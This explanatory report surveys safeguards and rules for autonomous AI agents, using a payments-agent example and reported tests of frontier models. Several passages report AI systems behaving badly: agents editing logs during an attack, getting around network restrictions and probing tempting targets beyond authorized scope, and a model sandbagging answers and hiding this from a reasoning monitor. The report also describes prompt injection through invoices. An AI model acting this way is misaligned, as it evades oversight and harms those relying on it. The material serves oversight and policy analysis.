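The testers also had little to lose. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A bookkeeper responsible for the company's money might read requests more carefully. On the other hand, the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, and a good forged invoice would be harder to spot.

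Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they follow that advice, the manual sessions include riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

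Anthropic also benefits commercially when people manually approve fewer actions. It says teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and its *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. An independent repetition of the experiment would be valuable, although Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the experiment wrong.

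### Attention and trust

Trust and attention seem to change on different timescales. Users switch off approval more often as they gain experience over hundreds of sessions, as we would expect if good experiences made them trust the agent more. Some of the increase may also arise because people who dislike the agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. The testers' refusal rate fell within a single session, which looks more like fatigue than a considered judgement that the agent was reliable.

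Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way, by letting it proceed and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Users' reasons for interrupting give this view only limited support. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but most of the common reasons concern getting the work done. A user who notices that the agent is editing the wrong file may still miss that it has exposed a password.

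People are also less involved when the work is harder. Among Anthropic's business customers and other users of its programming interface, 87% of actions on very simple tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment supports that conclusion for routine commands. It is weaker evidence about approving a few unusual actions, such as an $80,000 payment that comes up once a week, because the testers performed much worse after dozens of requests.

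An agent can make fewer requests by asking only when it is unsure. Shavit and colleagues recommend this along with cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would prefer not to spend money. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks. The payments agent might ask which of two orders an invoice belongs to. But this safeguard depends on the agent's propensities, and an agent that is confident a forged invoice is genuine won't ask about it.

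### Logs and automatic monitoring

A log lets people review many more actions than they could approve one at a time, and it doesn't slow the agent down. For each payment, the company could record the invoice, the matching order, the agent's reasoning and the source of the bank details. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents can be easier to follow than human employees, because developers can have them record everything automatically.

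The same paper notes that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The recorded reasoning may also be misleading. Shavit and colleagues cite early findings that models don't always rely on the reasoning they write down, and warn that a model asked to justify a past action is likely to make up an explanation. The company should therefore keep the bank's record of each payment as well as the agent's account. Some agents edited logs during the attack on Hugging Face, so the company should also make sure that its agent can't edit the log.

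Because people don't have time to review everything an agent does, Shavit and colleagues suggest having a second AI system do it. If the monitor is as large as the agent and reads all its output, the computing cost could double. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss more. They expected price competition to push companies toward less monitoring. Anthropic has reduced that pressure by no longer charging users on several plans for the auto mode classifier.

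A monitor can also share the agent's weaknesses. An invoice might contain hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. If the monitor reads the same text, the attack might work on both systems, and nobody would receive a warning.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test could show very little about how much auto mode helps. The effect of automatic review was easier to see in OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when its own automatic review was on. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model.

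In a separate test, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. In response, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were unusually malicious, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Logs detailed enough to explain a payment also contain private information about suppliers and employees. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) therefore describes versions of logging and monitoring that collect more or less data, and considers how these records could concentrate power among those who hold them. Shavit and colleagues also worry that governments could use monitoring to exert control.

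### Reversible actions

People can rely on a log only if they can still undo the damage when they read it. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. They recommend that any action people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than one that needs approval.

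The company could have the agent schedule each payment for the next day, so the bookkeeper has time to cancel it. But suppliers would wait longer, and the company may miss discounts for prompt payment. The delay also helps only if someone checks the list before the money goes out.

Requiring human approval for irreversible actions is much more practical if those actions are rare. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval for about four of them. But almost half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to undo, so a payments agent would need approval more often.

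It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible, though. A command that discards changes to a program destroys work only if nobody has saved a copy. Anthropic now has its classifier check for unsaved work before allowing such a command. Similarly, a mistaken payment can usually be recovered from a long-standing supplier but probably not from a criminal.

### Interruption

If the bookkeeper notices several strange payments, she needs a way to stop the agent immediately. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between ending the whole run and halting one type of action by withdrawing the access it needs. If the company revokes the agent's bank credentials, the payments stop but the agent can still help work out what happened.

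Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause problems. If it has sent 120 of 300 payments, someone who restarts the job may pay those 120 suppliers twice. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script that would send the accounts department a list of the payments that had gone through. Preparing a fallback gets harder as tasks become more complicated, and a good one might need its own agent. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well such fallbacks work.

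The off-switch also has to stop any other agents the first one has started, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the switch. Since the user may be unable or unwilling to act, Shavit and colleagues want the company that runs the agent and the data centre that hosts it to be able to stop it too. They also suggest automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. But switching an agent off could sometimes do more harm than leaving it on, for example if it is helping in a medical emergency.

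### Identifiers

A supplier that receives a strange payment request from an unknown agent may not know whom to call. Shavit and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads to the person or company responsible for it. They would allow anonymity in many situations, but a bank could demand identification before accepting a payment order. An identifier makes misuse riskier for the person behind it and helps the victim find someone to hold responsible, though it doesn't stop a bad payment.

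*Visibility into AI Agents* compares identifiers with the watermarks that some companies add to AI-generated images and text. Identifiers cover more than watermarks because they also apply when an agent uses a tool or an outside service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identifiers as part of a larger set of shared protocols, comparable to those that secure web traffic. These protocols would also help people detect and remedy harmful actions.

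Criminals have good reason to forge or omit an agent's identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tests a way to trace agents without requiring every agent to be registered. Investigators place distinctive content, called a canary, where the suspect agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that content. Canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the paper uses canaries that depend on meaning. These survive paraphrasing, and filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task.

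This method needs a supplier that keeps searchable records, which raises the privacy problem again. It also seems unlikely to help against someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer.

### Levels of autonomy

The company can combine these safeguards in different ways, depending on how much it wants the bookkeeper to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which would look like this for the payments agent:

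| Level | User's role | How the agent handles payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up an order or fills in a form when the bookkeeper asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the invoices with the bookkeeper, who can take over its share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and regularly asks for the bookkeeper's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the bookkeeper only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential payment |
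| 5 | Observer | Pays everything; the bookkeeper can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The same model could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a company that gave its agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

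To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it without help and then adding human involvement until it reaches a required success rate. The result reflects the agent's ability as well as its design, so an agent that can't read scanned invoices would need help and get a low level even if its developer built it to work alone.

The levels also describe the role a user is supposed to play, which may differ from what the user actually does. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 4 agent that needs a simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can earn money alone, if the user will just approve. The experiment with dangerous commands shows that this kind of automatic approval is realistic. A company could hold a level 4 certificate even if its bookkeeper approved nearly everything without reading it.

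### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They examined how researchers and companies describe agents, and how more autonomy would affect values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to people. Errors build up over many steps, and an agent with access to several systems can cause harm by combining actions that are harmless on their own. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

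Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Human-written safeguards have a fixed scope, but an agent that creates new programs can do things its developers never considered. This idea of full autonomy differs from Feng and colleagues' level 5. A payments agent that pays every invoice unsupervised, but only through one fixed payment function, is at level 5 without being fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. An agent that writes and runs whatever code it likes on request, but stops after each step, could be fully autonomous in their sense without being at level 5.

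Because definitions differ, it is hard to say whether fully autonomous agents already exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that none are yet in operation. But coding agents routinely write and run new programs, so whether they count depends on how tightly their sandboxes and permissions restrict them.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They would still allow them in closed environments that can't affect the outside world, or where human intervention makes the results worse, for example because the information is too complex for people. A graduated approach also lets a company set different levels for different tasks. The payments agent could sort invoices at level 5, where a mistake does little harm, and send large payments at level 4.

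Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but they don't measure how much harm occurs at each level. In Anthropic's data, testers who had the final say over each command stopped few of the dangerous ones, which complicates Mitchell and colleagues' case for keeping people in control. A rule that only required a person to click "approve" would satisfy the demand for human control but provide little protection.

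Their best example is from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They had information that didn't come from the faulty system, whereas someone who approves an agent's request often sees only what the agent provides. The bookkeeper could similarly check a payment to a new account by calling the supplier on a number she already had. She couldn't do that for 300 invoices a week, but she could do it for the few with new bank details, provided the agent isn't permitted to pay them without her.

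## Rules triggered by agentic capability

A rule that requires a safeguard needs a trigger, which is the fact that makes the safeguard compulsory. The payments agent could become more dangerous in four ways. The developer could replace its model with a more capable one, or train the model in a way that makes it more inclined to get around a refusal. The company could let the agent add new suppliers, or start using it to pay wages. A rule triggered by only one of these changes could miss the other three.

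Leading AI developers mostly use capability to decide when rules apply. Under the EU's code of practice, they also assess propensities and affordances. Singapore's framework applies when an organisation deploys an agent.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The second rule matters for agents because they can do harm before release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

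OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

1. Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them.
2. Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

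Both conditions describe work over many steps, so a model that could explain every known attack might meet neither. To test for them, OpenAI has to let the model act, and the result depends on the scaffold, tools and budget as well as the weights.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Each company defines its own levels, so a rating from one can't be converted into a rating from another.

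### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent gets the source code and a short description of each flaw, and has to use the flaw to gain increasing control over the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The score counts the best of five attempts, so it doesn't mean Astra succeeds every time.

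OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these, Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

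The first condition concerns unknown flaws, so tests that start from a known flaw are only indirect evidence about it. OpenAI's experts therefore set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra ran in the Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents, additional copies of the agent that work on parts of the job.

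After 29 hours, Astra could run commands on a computer that opened a malicious web page. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. This took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got more mixed results. They appear here with a test of OpenAI's own:

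| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: the hardest challenges of this kind | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI: breaking out of software that confines programs | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Both of OpenAI's conditions concern hardened targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The conditions don't specify how much protection makes a system "hardened" or how many systems count as "many", and the experts' tests covered only one browser and one operating system. The rating was therefore a judgement call, and probably the right one. Tests establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, and failing to rate a dangerous model Critical could leave it poorly guarded, which is worse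 than the delay caused by a mistaken Critical rating.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI began acting before it had decided on the rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported that Astra now needed the company's strictest level of security. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because they didn't yet meet that standard.

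Automatic monitoring also had to cover every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitor found something worrying. If it looked like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the monitor detected a possible breach. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

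OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, so it is hard to tell how much it would have slowed down because of the capability threshold alone.

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the Critical rating, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Some safeguards change how the model tends to respond. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards limit what people can do with the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. A version of the company's internal monitoring also covers customers and can halt a task that looks unauthorised.

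OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released it on November 5 to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. The company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Those exploits would help an attacker, but the companies that maintain Linux also need them to confirm and repair the flaws.

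### The threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI also has a threshold for AI self-improvement and rated Astra below High. The concern is that a model able to do AI research could help develop more powerful models faster than people could check them.

One of the five tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a handful could determine whether a model reaches that level.

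In another test, the agent has five hours and one powerful chip to improve a small open model. Its reward is

(score of the agent's version − score of the original) / (score of the official tuned version − score of the original)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the original scored 20%, the official version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the reward would be 0.75 (these scores are invented). A language model checks each run, and an agent that trained its model on the test questions gets zero.

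These tests measure useful parts of research at a small scale. OpenAI acknowledges that a similar test of pretraining doesn't show that a model could design and run the largest training runs. In most of the tests, someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success, and choosing them well is a large part of a researcher's job. A model could therefore score well without being able to replace a research team. A model that falls short of the threshold could still speed up a team that chose the problems for it.

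### When a model doesn't show its ability

A capability threshold works only if the test measures what the model can do, and refusals can hide this, as OpenAI's biology results illustrate. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. It refused to answer another 16 questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers. Counting these as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI reports both figures and uses the higher one as a conservative upper limit on what the model knows.

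A model might also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which is harder to see than a refusal. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told the model to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

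OpenAI had to instruct Astra to hide its abilities, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own. But the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that hid them. A low score is therefore good evidence of low ability only if there is separate evidence that the model was trying to do well.

### Tendencies as a trigger

A threshold based only on capability also treats two equally able models the same, even if one is much more likely to misuse its ability. OpenAI tested this tendency by giving models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and planting tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without the usual production safeguards, Sol, the less capable model, tried to get into those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

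The UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test gave the opposite ranking, although it counted completed attacks rather than attempts. Astra's perfect record in OpenAI's test therefore doesn't mean that it never attacks without permission. OpenAI later added a warning that passing its tests without failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in other settings.

A developer can still use bad results to hold a model back. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Propensity tests are better suited to holding a model back than to clearing it for release, because a few unauthorised actions are enough to establish a problem that even a long test may miss.

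### The EU's code of practice

The most detailed attempt to cover all three properties is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It is for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models whose effects could spread across society. An appendix lists possible sources of this risk, and many of them concern agents:

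| Property | Examples from the appendix |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, long-term planning, using tools, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | Acting against human intent, disregard for the law, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools or infrastructure, degree of human oversight, number of users, how easily someone could remove the guardrails |

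The appendix's classification isn't perfect. For example, it lists unreliable performance as a propensity, although an agent may be unreliable because it lacks an ability. The list is still useful because it makes developers consider risks that a test of ability alone would miss.

Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories must evaluate the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. They must use a scaffold and tools like those they expect customers to use, and put at least as much effort into elicitation as a relevant attacker could.

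They then sort the results into risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities. Developers may add propensities and risk estimates. So although signatories study all three properties, a developer could define the tiers that trigger stronger safeguards by capability alone. Each decision must also include a safety margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation.

If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must deal with it before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It must then reassess the risk. Before a model goes on the market, the developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes the test results.

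A full assessment is due at least before release and after certain later changes. In between, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training, a wider group of users or a change in affordances. A change in affordances is a sensible trigger for agents because a model's old test results may no longer apply once it is connected to the open internet, even though its weights are the same. However, a research model that never goes on the market may get only the lighter tests, and models of this kind did most of the damage in July.

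### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can either follow the Code or show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way. Samwald and colleagues add that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Developers that haven't signed the Code are still subject to these powers.

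The Act uses another trigger, training compute, to decide which models these stricter duties cover. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a poor test result can't lower it. But the number doesn't change when someone gives the finished model better tools or lets it run longer. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, rose by dozens of points when only the scaffold changed.

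The limit may also cover too many models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. They doubted the limit would keep working, because it had applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability tends to fall, so a fixed limit will eventually cover models that are far less capable than the leading ones.

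### Rules for organisations that use agents

Developers can't foresee every agent that customers will build. Singapore's government addressed the customers instead on January 22, 2026, when it launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the country's digital ministry, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts, which would apply to the payments agent roughly as follows:

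- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** The company works out what a wrong payment could cost, then restricts the agent's access to the bank account.
- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** It names someone who is responsible for the payments and can intervene.
- **Use technical controls and processes.** It tests the agent before use and monitors it afterwards.
- **Enable users to act responsibly.** It tells the bookkeeper what the agent can do and where it tends to fail.

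Singapore's framework applies when an organisation deploys an agent, so it covers a weak model with access to a bank account as well as a strong one. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that it also covers agents bought from another company. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company whose bookkeeping agent made a bad payment would still be responsible, even if someone else built the agent.

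NIST, the US standards agency, is also working on standards for agents. Its standards are normally voluntary, but they can become binding in practice if customers or insurers insist on them.

Organisations often can't find out enough about an agent to judge its risks, which deployment rules depend on them doing. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23, so at least 18 had neither. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished tests don't help a customer decide whether to trust an agent with money.

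### An agent can differ from the model that was tested

An evaluation of the underlying model can only partly substitute for these missing results, because the company that builds an agent adds its own instructions, tools, memory and permissions, each of which can change what the system does. ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could greatly reduce harmful behaviour in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack, but another scaffold could make behaviour worse.

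A new agent can also appear after the developer has finished testing the model. On September 29, almost four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI could update the card because it built both the model and the agents. If another company had built the agents, OpenAI might not have known which tools they had.

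The EU's Code covers only part of this gap. Signatories assess models rather than the finished systems that contain them, but they have to consider other software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The developer of a model used in a payments agent could foresee that customers would connect it to a bank account, but probably not that one customer would let the agent change suppliers' bank details without approval. Only that customer can test the whole system, and it is also the one that can remove the permission.

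### Use as a trigger

Some rules depend on what people use a system for. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. OpenAI applied the same logic when it decided to give vetted security workers access to GPT-6 Cyber, because defenders and criminals can use the same exploit.

Rules triggered by use make sense for a system with one job, but a general agent may sort emails and screen job applicants on the same day. Its developer can't know which rules will apply, and its user may not notice when they change. A rule about intended use can also fail to cover what the agent does on its own. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability on simulated targets, and the harm came from actions outside that authorised test.

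### Voluntary and mandatory rules

The main arguments for voluntary rules are that companies can act quickly and know their own models well. OpenAI imposed new security requirements on Astra within 11 days of announcing that it might be Critical, far faster than a legislature could have acted. Its staff also knew details of the model that no regulator had. By contrast, the people who had to turn the EU's Act into practical measures already had doubts about its computing limit.

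Voluntary rules can also affect how companies work. OpenAI reported that the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its research. After another agent got around network restrictions on September 20, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November announcement. OpenAI can now stop research agents from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to notice the problem first.

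Under a voluntary framework, the company that wants to release a model also decides how dangerous the model is and which safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misbehaviour by models used inside the company. But it objects that the framework doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. A company can also change its own rules. In August, while it was still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but a voluntary system doesn't guarantee that.

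Competition makes this problem worse. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping to a voluntary rule, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep to it is only about 60%. With clauses like OpenAI's, the decisions aren't independent, because one developer's lapse gives the others a reason to relax their own rules.

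A law can remove that excuse by binding every developer at once, which is the strongest argument for mandatory rules. But it can't fix flaws in the tests it relies on. If a developer can't detect that a model is hiding an ability, a regulator who reads the developer's report probably can't either. A law that named particular tests would also go out of date as models mastered them, and developers might train their models to pass them.

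These problems are reasons for a law that sets the duty but leaves the methods open, as the EU has done, and for checks by people who don't work for the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside researchers assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days later, describes using safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage.

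The outside assessors could test whether those arguments are sound, but the programme is a voluntary pilot. Signatories to the EU's Code, by contrast, must get qualified outsiders to evaluate a model unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. If the results leave doubts, the Commission can now demand access to the model itself.
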